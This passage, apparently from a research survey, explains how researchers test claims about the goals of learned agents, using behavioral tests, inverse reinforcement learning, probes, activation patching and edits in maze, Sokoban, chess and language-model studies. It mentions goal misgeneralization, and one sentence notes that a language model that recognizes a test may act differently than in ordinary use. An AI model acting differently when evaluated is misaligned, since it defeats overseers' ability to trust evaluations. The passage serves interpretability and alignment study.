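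In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran separating tests on a much larger scale. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned 1 point, and every other step subtracted 0.1. Three colors and four shapes gave 12 possible objects, and they trained one agent on each. They then copied each agent and trained every copy further on one of eight red or black objects. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

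Each test maze contained two objects. Adding one new color and two new shapes brought the number of objects to 24, which form 276 pairs. Each agent ran 100 mazes per pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any. In training, the agents had earned rewards for only one kind of object at a time, so nothing had required their choices between two objects to be coherent.

The choices were nevertheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score V, calculated in the same way as chess ratings, with

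P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((V_B − V_A)/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For each agent, they fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores picked the object that the agent reached more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairs. This average leaves out near-ties, and it also covers further agents that trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze. The method could have failed badly. No set of scores can describe an agent that prefers crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses.

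Shape usually influenced the agents more than color. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the color of the maze walls, had the weakest. Agents also kept earlier goals. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it valued the second object's new feature much less than it would have otherwise.

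Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model of training that they call latent policy gradients. It describes an agent by ten numbers w, one for each color and shape, in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. In a simplified version that treats all features alike, an object with features φ has the value φ · w, and training on it changes w to

w + [(1/τ − φ · w) / ‖φ‖²] φ.

Here 1/τ is the training object's final value, and ‖φ‖² is its number of features, which is 2. The rule divides the value the object still lacks equally between its color and its shape.

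Suppose 1/τ is 2 and every feature starts at 0. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the agent is then trained on a red diamond, that object starts at 1 because it is red. Training raises it to 2 by adding 0.5 to each of its features, which brings red to 1.5 and diamond to 0.5. Cross stays at 1. An agent trained only on the red diamond would value diamond at 1, twice as much. The two-stage agent values a red cross at 2.5 and a red diamond at 2, so the model predicts that it will usually choose the cross, even though it most recently earned rewards for the diamond.

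In the full model, the agent can learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The model uses the same 57 parameters for all 298 agents. On training histories left out of the fit, its average prediction error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for guessing at random and 0.207 for a version that used only the last stage of training. A version that used both stages but not their order had an error of 0.155, so the order mattered little overall. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used one type of network and one kind of task.

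These experiments provide good evidence for behavior claims. The claim "This agent acts as if crosses are worth more than rings" predicts choices that weren't used to infer it. The experiments also support training claims, including the less obvious one that an agent goes for blue objects because of a reward that ended a whole stage earlier.

The mechanism claim remains open because different mechanisms could produce the same scores. One network might rate both objects and compare the ratings. Another might go to whichever object it detects first and have become better at detecting crosses. The ten numbers are part of Brown and Young's model of the agents, and the researchers didn't look for them in the networks. A score also averages over many mazes, so it would hide goals that change with context. Other researchers have found such goals in a maze-solving network.

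### How much more tests could settle

According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), an observer who could build any environment would need surprisingly few tests. The paper separates ambiguity that more environments can remove from ambiguity that will always remain. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. Moving the walls so that the shortest routes no longer pass y would show whether the agent prefers routes through y. Making x harder to reach would show how much y is worth. If the agent chooses y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, the observer learns something about the relative size of the two rewards, which someone needs to know before claiming that a robot weights speed above safety.

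Amin and Singh give a procedure for testing a recovered reward in situations that separate it from its rivals. They assume that the agent always acts optimally, that its reward depends only on its current state, and that the observer can see what the agent would do in every state.

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose, in each pair, between staying where it is and moving to the other state. The better state wins. Repeat this with the winners until only the best state is left, and find the worst in the same way.
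2. For every other state s, let the agent choose between staying in s and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α until the agent is almost indifferent.

The reward of s is then 1 − α, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. One environment can test all the states at once, and each adjustment halves the uncertainty, so the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε) for d states and an acceptable error of ε. For seven states and an error of 0.01, about a dozen environments are enough.

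The scale of the reward remains arbitrary, and no test can exclude a reward that is the same everywhere. If the agent ignores reward, this constant reward would be the only candidate left. Suppose "right" means staying put and "left" means switching to the other state in the pair. An agent that always chooses "right" stays in whichever state it starts in, which is optimal only if both states have the same reward. After enough pairs, the observer would have to conclude that every state has the same reward, so the reward explains nothing about the agent's behavior.

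Few testers have this much control, and Amin and Singh also consider an observer who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. Watching the agent in a single maze was not enough to recover these values. They tried 100 mazes with several settings each, and even the best combination typically misjudged at least one square by more than 5. They prove that always picking the next maze guaranteed to rule out the most remaining candidate reward functions takes only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

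The agent's beliefs about the world complicate these tests. Suppose the agent in the corridor wants the cheese but has learned that cheese is always by the blank wall, and doesn't check. It will go right in Test A and left in Test B, just as an agent that wants to reach the far end would. Letting the run continue after the agent arrives might separate the two, because an agent that wanted the cheese would have a reason to turn back.

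Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much uncertainty such beliefs can create even when the observer knows the agent's goal. They assume the agent chooses what is best according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watched the agent. In a new environment, the model may be wrong, and the observer doesn't know what it predicts.

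In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to give patients the best chance of recovery. At first, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 would work for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half, which contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to treatment 1's lead in the whole population. Then a second drug gives everyone this blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment at that blood pressure, so the system might believe anything from treatment 1 helping all of them and treatment 0 none, to the reverse. Its estimate of treatment 1's overall lead could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Because this range includes both negative and positive values, the observer can't predict which treatment the system will choose.

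Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows only that the environment has changed, and not how, its past behavior rules out no decision. The same is true if the agent pursues a substitute for the goal the observer has in mind and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related. If the observer knows that the substitute counts at least 90% of apparent recoveries as recoveries, the lead of treatment 1 must be between −0.64 and 0.82, which is wider than before but still informative. A failed prediction in a new environment can therefore mean that the observer has the wrong reward, or has the right reward but is wrong about what the agent believes.

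### Measuring how well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the behavior claim into a number. They compare the agent with imaginary agents that pursue the goal more or less reliably, and measure how much better the best match predicts its choices than chance does. For a utility function U, which plays the same role as a reward function, and a single choice among n actions, the measure is

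G(π, U) = max over β of E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)],

where the average is over the situations s and actions a that occur when the agent follows its policy π. The imaginary agent π_β picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)), where Q is the action's expected utility under U. For several choices in a row, the terms add up.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best match also heads for the cheese 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β is then half as large.

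The score depends heavily on which situations it covers. Here is how the corridor agent that always moves right would score on its first step from cell 4, if each situation occurs equally often and the utility is 1 for a step toward the goal and −1 for a step away:

| Situations | Goal: the cheese | Goal: the far end |
|---|---|---|
| Training corridor only | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Training corridor and Test A | 0 | 0.69 |
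| Training corridor, Test A and Test B | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the training corridor alone, both wrong explanations get the highest possible score. The tests lower both scores to almost 0. The final score for cheese is above 0 because the agent moves away from the cheese in two of the three situations, and under this measure, reliably avoiding something counts as being directed at it.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the situations covered and warn that the choice of variables matters too. If the utility function can depend on the actions themselves, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. "It wants to move right" would then score 0.69 in every row of the table without explaining anything.

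Goals that are easy to reach get lower scores. When the researchers enlarged the target area in a small grid world, even an agent that pursued the goal perfectly scored lower, because more of the alternative behaviors would also have done well. Rajcic and Søgaard describe the extreme case, in which a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so seeking the hole looks the same as wandering. A test is therefore informative only if the agent's choices affect how well it achieves the goal.

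### Incompetence and recognized tests

An agent that fails to reach the cheese in a new corridor may want something else, or it may not know what to do there. Langosco and colleagues tried to separate these cases by asking whether an agent's path is more probable if it is heading for some goal or if it is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that an agent was goal-directed when it kept walking to the goal's old location, and a probability of about 0.07 for an agent that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. Their definition of goal misgeneralization also requires the agent to receive low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they don't formally specify what counts as low.

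Rajcic and Søgaard discuss another approach, in which Everitt and colleagues first measure what an agent can do in controlled tasks, then work out the best it could achieve with those abilities and compare that with what it does. For the corridor agent, this would mean checking that it can walk left before concluding from Test A that it doesn't care about cheese.

With language models, there is the further problem that a model that recognizes a test may act differently in it than in ordinary use.

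## Testing whether an internal representation of the goal drives the action

An agent could pass every behavioral test for seeking cheese without encoding how much cheese is worth. Its policy might just be a list of actions, one for each combination of its own position and the cheese's. Behavior can't rule this out, so testing whether an internal representation of the goal drives the action requires changing something inside the agent. Researchers have looked inside agents that solve mazes, push boxes and play chess. They have found several things that people might call a goal, but a reward explanation refers to only one of them.

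### Four things that can look like a goal

When the corridor planner is in cell 4 and the cheese is in cell 7, it has the location of a goal object (cell 7), a plan (right, right, right), value estimates (0.729 for going right and 0.590 for going left), and a function that ranks outcomes (the weights (1, 0)). Strictly speaking, the explanation "it went right because of its reward for cheese" refers to the ranking function.

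An agent can represent where a goal is and act on that representation without representing how good the goal is. For example, a network might mark the location of the cheese and always walk to whatever location is marked, with nothing inside it that represents cheese as better or worse than anything else.

Suppose a researcher can overwrite each of these contents and hold it at the new setting:

| Content | Normal setting | New setting | Move if the cheese is in cell 7 | Move if the cheese is in cell 1 |
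|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the goal object | Cell 7 | Cell 1 | Left | Left |
| Plan | Right, right, right | Left, left, left | Left | Left |
| Value estimates | 0.729 right, 0.590 left | 0.590 right, 0.729 left | Left | Left |
| Ranking function | Cheese is worth 1 | Cheese is worth −1 | Left | Right |

When the cheese is in cell 7, every edit sends the agent left, so redirecting the agent doesn't show what the researcher changed. When the cheese is in cell 1, only the agent with the edited ranking function walks right, away from the cheese. Because a ranking function applies to every situation, while a location, plan or value estimate describes only one, editing the ranking function should also change the agent's choices in new corridors to match the new ranking.

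### Reading the information, then changing it

The usual first step is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some property, such as which cell the cheese is in, from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results. If it predicts the property accurately, the activations contain that information in a form that a simple calculation can extract. If it fails, the information may be missing, or the network may store it in a more complicated form.

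A probe's success can be misleading because the probe may compute the goal itself rather than read it from the network. A network's input determines all its activations, unless the network involves randomness. *Before the Choice* (2026) concludes that the activations can't contain information that wasn't already in the input, so what matters is how the network organizes and uses that information. Researchers therefore train comparison probes on the raw input or on the activations of an untrained network. If these do just as well, training the network hasn't made the information any easier to find.

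In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe another control, training the probe on random labels. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones is mostly memorizing. They also recommend simple probes, since a flexible enough probe can find a pattern in noise. The examples also have to vary, because a probe that always answers "cell 7" would be right on every example from the training corridor.

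Even if the information passes these checks, the agent may not use it. It may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer, or it may serve a different output. When a critic shares layers with the policy, for instance, a probe might find predicted reward in those layers even if the policy doesn't depend on it. The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with the property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports that probes can succeed on properties a model doesn't need for its task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the task depends on the property.

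To find out whether a model uses the information, *Amnesic Probing* removes it. If the activations form a list h and the probe's learned numbers form a list v, then

h′ = h − (v · h / ‖v‖²) v

takes out the part of h that the probe responds to. With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 1), the result is (−0.5, 0.5). Now v · h′ is 0, as it would be for any other h, so the probe gives the same answer whatever the input.

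If the agent does worse after the information is removed, it probably used that information, but almost any damage to a network can make it perform worse. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two controls. Removing an equal amount of random information should do less harm, and restoring the removed information should bring performance close to its original level. The removal must also be complete and leave other information intact, which is hard to achieve. If the agent does no worse, it may still have been using the information, because the network can use another copy stored elsewhere.

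Activation patching can show that the agent goes where its activations represent the cheese to be, whereas removing the cheese's location from the activations can show only that the agent needs that information. A researcher records the activations from a run with the cheese in cell 1 and copies some of them into a run with the cheese in cell 7. The agent still sees the cheese in cell 7, so if it turns left, toward cell 1, the copied activations carried information that affects its choice.

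The copied activations may have carried more than the cheese's location. One control is to copy the same activations from a run where the cheese is in the same place but other things differ, which should have little effect on the agent's actions. Another is to copy an equal number of other activations. If copying the original activations has no effect, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or only some of the relevant activations.

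The last step is to set activations by hand so that they represent a new goal. This test is demanding because the researcher has to predict where the agent will go, and nothing in the agent's input shows it the new goal. If the agent gets there while still steering competently around walls, the edit has probably changed something the agent uses to steer. However, a large edit can push a network into a state it never enters on its own, and the predicted behavior may then come from a process the agent doesn't normally use, as in a deviant causal chain. Random edits of the same size are a useful control. If an edit fails, it may have been too weak, or other parts of the network may have outweighed it.

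### A maze network that goes for cheese or a corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) located a goal representation inside a trained policy network, to their knowledge for the first time. They studied a 3.5-million-parameter network from the goal misgeneralization experiments of Langosco and colleagues. It was trained in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

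The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split, and tried to predict which one the network would take. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A regression on three features was right 82.4% of the time on mazes that weren't used to fit it. The features were the number of steps from the split to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The network was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger.

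The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid over the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at them and found 11 with high activations where the cheese was. They then replaced these channels' activations with ones from other mazes. The network's most likely action at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the action mostly through the cheese's location, though not entirely.

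They also patched 11 channels chosen at random. This time they measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square, most of which involve no choice between cheese and corner. For the cheese channels, the change was 1.26% with the cheese in a random place and 0.88% with the cheese in the same place. For the random channels, it was 0.54% and 0.60%. Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location differed. The gap is small, and Mini and colleagues acknowledge that it is smaller than they would expect if the channels encoded only the cheese's location.

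Next, the researchers tried to give the network a goal by setting a single activation in one channel to 5.5, out of 32,768 activations at that point in the network. This often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, but it didn't work everywhere, and places far from the path to the top-right corner were harder to target. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

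These experiments are good evidence that the network represents the location of a goal object and acts on it. Another experiment helps show whether the researchers had also found how much the network values cheese. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the activations made the network much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding it had no effect, although raising the value of cheese should make the network more likely to go for it. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position, whereas lowering the value of cheese should work wherever the cheese is. In most of the mazes they examined, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Subtracting it therefore seems to remove information about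 where the cheese is rather than lower the value the network places on it.

### Several goals and one set of weights

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues "multiple, context-dependent goals". This doesn't by itself rule out a single set of reward weights, because discounting makes the value of each goal depend on its distance. Suppose the reward is 1 for the cheese and 2 for the corner, the run ends when the agent reaches either one, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. At a fork 12 steps from the corner, the corner's discounted value is 2 × 0.9¹², or about 0.565. If the cheese is 3 steps away, its value is 0.729, so the agent goes for the cheese. In another maze with the same rewards, where the cheese is 10 steps away, its value is only about 0.349, so the agent goes for the corner.

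But fixed weights like these also make predictions that fail. If only steps matter, cheese just behind a wall should be no more attractive than cheese the same number of steps away in the open. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance helped predict the choice after they accounted for the number of steps, as if seeing cheese nearby drew the network toward it. This evidence is fairly weak. Leaving out straight-line distance lowered the regression's accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. When they fitted the regression to each of 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, straight-line distance had no weight in three and the opposite sign in one.

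The role of the corner is a bigger problem for fixed weights. With fixed weights, the agent should choose the corner over the cheese more often when the corner is nearer, but the distance from the split to the corner, taken alone, predicted the choice no better than always guessing "cheese". The distance between the cheese and the corner was the most useful of the three features, and accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. Perhaps the network responds more strongly to cheese the closer it is to where cheese used to be.

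An observer could keep a single set of weights by adding a feature for cheese near the corner, which is reasonable if the new weights predict choices in new mazes. Even then, "it weights cheese above the corner" is incomplete for this network, because any such ratio would have to be given for a particular cheese location.

### Plans in agents that push boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban well, although its designers gave it no model of the world and no search procedure. They wanted to know whether the network had learned to plan anyway, meaning that it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

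The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe received as input only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw puzzle. Drawn on the board, their predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

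To test whether these plans drive the agent's actions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route and its vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. When the edit concerned the agent's own path, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer. Edits concerning a box's path succeeded in 56% to 81%. To check how often other disturbances of similar size would produce the same results, they also added vectors from untrained probes, which succeeded about 30% of the time for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for a box's path.

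An edit counted as successful only if the agent still solved the level, so the successful edits changed how the agent got the boxes onto the targets, not whether it tried to. This is strong evidence that a plan drives the agent's actions, but a plan is not a ranking of outcomes. The researchers' evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is mostly examples in which it drops a direct route that turns out to be blocked and forms a longer one. A process that only checks for obstacles could also do this.

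Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain how a network of the same design builds its plans. They didn't need probes because individual channels hold the plan. In a "push right" channel, a high activation on a square means that a box there will go right. They identified 59 of these path channels and 37 others. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which still cut the share by 41.3%.

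The network builds a route in stages:

1. It activates the path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Small patterns of connections, the plan-extension kernels, copy this activation to the next square in the same direction, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls produce negative activations, which travel back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. If two routes for the same box remain, each suppresses the other, and the one with the stronger activation wins.

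Taufeeque and colleagues also rewrote path channels to make the agent take a different next action. Editing the channels for box movements worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probes. For the agent's own movements, the channels worked 53.2% of the time and the probes 20.7%. According to the researchers, the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely accompany the plan.

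### Where the value of a plan comes in

The training reward for this network was 10 for solving a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every step. The penalty for each step could explain why the network usually takes short routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with two routes to the target, one of 13 steps and one of 7. They initialized the network's path channels with both routes, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network took the 13-step route, which reached the target with a stronger activation. When they left out three squares of the long route and two of the short one, the network took the short route. So it doesn't seem to count steps. Plans grow one square at a time, so a short route usually connects first and suppresses the others before they are complete.

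This was a single hand-built level, but the result matches what the researchers found in the connections. The step-penalty explanation is good as a behavior claim, since in ordinary levels the network acts as if each step were penalized. It is plausible as a training claim, because the penalty would have favored networks that waste few steps, but testing this would require training another network without the penalty. It appears to be false as a mechanism claim, because the network's preference for short routes comes from how fast plans grow, not from a stored step penalty that someone could find and lower.

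The network has a critic that estimates value, which Taufeeque and colleagues think works by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the critic calculates expected reward from a route the network has already chosen. Someone who found this estimate with a probe and concluded that it produced the route would be reversing cause and effect.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a model that searches among options for one that satisfies its own objective. They point out that positive activation starts at the targets, that obstacles lower it, and that the network picks the route with more activation, much as an agent might pick the action with the highest value. They also acknowledge biases in the process. For example, the connections for "down" are stronger than those for "right", which breaks ties.

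Whether this counts as an objective depends on how strictly one defines the term. The network favors routes that reach a target over routes that don't, which is a minimal ranking of outcomes. But the activations rank routes partly by strength and timing, and the researchers found nothing that weighs steps against boxes as the training reward does. They also say they can't explain all of the network's choices. For example, moving the agent's starting position by one square sometimes changes its plan for no apparent reason.

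### A chess network that finds the right move and plays another

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally searches through many possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied only the network that suggests moves. They asked whether the network itself works out later moves when given a single position.

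The researchers tested Leela, a chess network, on puzzles with one winning move. They used patching, which replaces some of the network's activations on a puzzle with its activations on a second position. The two positions had to be similar, because patching between very different positions would transfer many kinds of information at once. The researchers therefore tried many small changes to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected a weaker network's. Such changes are more likely to matter for what happens several moves later than for how the board looks now.

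The network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. In one of the later layers, patching the square where the player's next piece would land after the opponent's reply lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle that was not directly involved in the first move or in the change to the board lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the finding to the player's third and fourth moves, with the fourth apparently close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead. The effects varied greatly between types of puzzle.

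Jenner and colleagues had selected puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied 8,648 puzzles in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* where the middle layers pointed to the correct move but Leela's final output was a different one. Leela's look-ahead worked much as it did in the solved puzzles, and blocking it made the correct move less likely. The later layers overrode the correct move, usually in favor of a quieter one.

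Leela's network suggests moves and also estimates the chance of winning from a position. Sandmann and colleagues compared its estimates for the positions after the correct move and after the move it suggested. In 97.0% of the puzzles, it gave the correct move a better chance of winning. These estimates contradict the explanation that the network played the quiet move because it expected that move to win more often. The network doesn't use the estimates when it suggests a move in a single pass. The full engine does use them during its search, and with enough search it finds the winning moves.

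The quiet moves don't match the training target either. Training adjusts the network toward the moves that the engine's search favors. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, it gave an average of 93.1% of its weight to the correct move. They suspect that the network learned a preference for safe play that suits ordinary positions and applies it even in positions that require sacrificing a piece.

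To test this, they added a vector to the activations that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. Of all the findings in these studies, this one comes closest to supporting the explanation "it weights speed above safety", because one edit shifted the trade-off across thousands of positions. But they had calculated the vector from how the activations affect the network's preference for safe moves, so it was almost bound to produce bolder play. It is more informative that bolder play restored so many correct moves, especially since random vectors helped much less.

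It is still unclear whether Sandmann and colleagues reversed the particular step that had gone wrong, because in a broader set of puzzles the same edit also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. This may be because winning moves in puzzles are so often bold. The researchers also don't identify how the network implements its caution. It could be a single weight on safety or many separate habits of avoiding danger, and these two possibilities would lead to different predictions about unfamiliar positions.

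### Why a model of the world is not a reward function

These studies each examine one or two kinds of network. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent enough at a wide range of tasks must contain a world model, however its designers built it. A world model here means estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The theorem does not show that these agents also contain a reward function, although planning uses both.

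The agents in the theorem receive a goal as input, along with their observations. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between two such sequences. The agent must achieve each of these goals with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's probability. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the whole state, that the world's rules don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

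To recover the world model, they give the agent choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. An experimenter could let the agent pursue either of two goals, that the door opens at most 3 times in 10 presses or that it opens more than 3 times, with a different first move for each. A competent agent picks the likelier goal. The experimenter then varies the number 3 until the agent's choice flips, which reveals roughly how often the door opens. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

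|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If a perfect agent (δ = 0) can handle goals with 51 parts, and a door opens half the time, an estimate of that probability recovered from the agent's choices is off by at most 0.1. An agent that can pursue only immediate goals doesn't need a world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover one from its choices.

The theorem doesn't yield a reward function because the experimenter supplies the goal. Whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model, Richens and colleagues infer a world model from a policy and a goal. Their agent would try to open the door or keep it shut, depending on the instruction, so the proof doesn't require it to prefer either outcome beforehand.

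The proof also uses only the agent's choices. It shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the world's rules, but not where in the network that information is or whether the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues say they don't establish that the agent uses it this way. Even a similar theorem about rewards would therefore not show whether an internal representation of the goal drives the agent's actions.

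If an agent is competent at many goals and reliably acts differently when given different ones, its choices must depend on which goal it received. "It went to cell 1 because someone told it to" can then be a faithful explanation, which we can easily test by changing the instruction. The list of "right" entries takes no instruction and is good at only one task, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

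## What has been found inside language models

A language model could contain the same kinds of things as the corridor planner: a record of where the goal is, a plan, an estimate of how well things are going, and something that ranks outcomes. Someone who explains an answer by saying that the model weights honesty above helpfulness is making a claim about the ranking, but most of what researchers have found so far is not a ranking of outcomes.

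### Neurons that predict a correct answer

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value estimates in models that solve math problems. They count a correct final answer as a reward of 1 and a wrong one as 0. The value of a half-written answer is then the probability that the model will get the problem right if it keeps writing.

Each layer of a model produces a long list of activations, and the researchers call each number in the list a neuron. They trained a probe V to estimate the value from all the neurons in one layer. The training compares each estimate with the next one. When the model adds a word, the error is

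δ = γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1}),

where s_t is the text so far, s_{t−1} is the text one step earlier and γ is the discount factor. At the end of the answer, the actual reward takes the place of the next estimate. With γ = 1, a probe that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has an error of 0.1, and training adjusts the probe to make the squares of these errors small.

Xu and colleagues then ranked the neurons by how heavily the probe relied on them and discarded the lowest-ranked. The probe predicted about as well with fewer than 1% of the neurons, and they called the remaining neurons value neurons.

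These predictions were only modestly accurate when the probe had just the question to go on, before the model had written anything. The score is how often the probe gives a higher value to a problem the model solved than to one it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of problems. The length of the question alone averaged 0.62 and did better than value neurons in the smallest model. Before the model starts its answer, then, value neurons may mostly reflect how hard the question looks. By the end of an answer, their scores were mostly above 0.8.

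Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that track changes in value, which they named dopamine neurons after the brain cells that signal when a reward is better or worse than expected. To estimate the value at the end of each paragraph of an answer, they had the model complete the answer from that point several times and took the share of correct completions. They then trained another probe to predict how much each paragraph had raised or lowered this share. Again, a small fraction of the neurons was enough to make the prediction. In one example, a neuron's activation peaked when the model found a crucial step, and in another it dropped just as the model made a mistake.

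The researchers used this probe to choose the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of math problems, averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. But the researchers' search program acted on the probe's estimates, so the improvement doesn't show that the model itself acts on them.

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model needs its value neurons by setting the top 1% of them in a layer to zero. In layer 2 of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, this cut accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2% to 37.0%. Accuracy was 77.0% when they zeroed the same number of random neurons, and 76.4% when they zeroed neurons picked by a probe for the next word. In layer 5, zeroing value neurons cut accuracy to 1.2%.

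Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 had little effect on questions that only require recalling a fact:

| Test | Type | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the neurons are specifically related to reward. But a recalled fact takes only a few words, while a solution to a math problem can take hundreds, and one error may ruin it. If the damage caused an error in one of every hundred steps, about 95% of five-step answers would be free of errors, but only about half of 70-step answers would be. Damage unrelated to reward could therefore produce a similar pattern.

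The researchers call their interventions preliminary and name two confounds. A probe trained on different sample answers might pick different neurons. The value neurons may also overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, and zeroing those could disrupt the network regardless of what they represent. Layer 3 shows some sign of this. Zeroing neurons chosen there by a standard method, which selects partly by activation size, cut accuracy to 48.2%, though zeroing the value neurons cut it further, to 13.6%.

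Even if later experiments rule out these confounds, a value neuron is not a reward weight. A model can track its chance of being right without preferring right answers to wrong ones, just as a student can be sure she will fail an exam without caring about the result. The researchers chose to count correct answers as reward. If they had rewarded answers of more than 500 words instead, they might have found neurons that predict long answers, but this wouldn't mean that the model values length.

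Zeroing the value neurons made the model worse at math, as many kinds of damage would, so this result isn't evidence of a ranking. Reversing a ranking should produce a model that still reasons well but uses its reasoning to get the answer wrong.

### A map, a goal and a useless key

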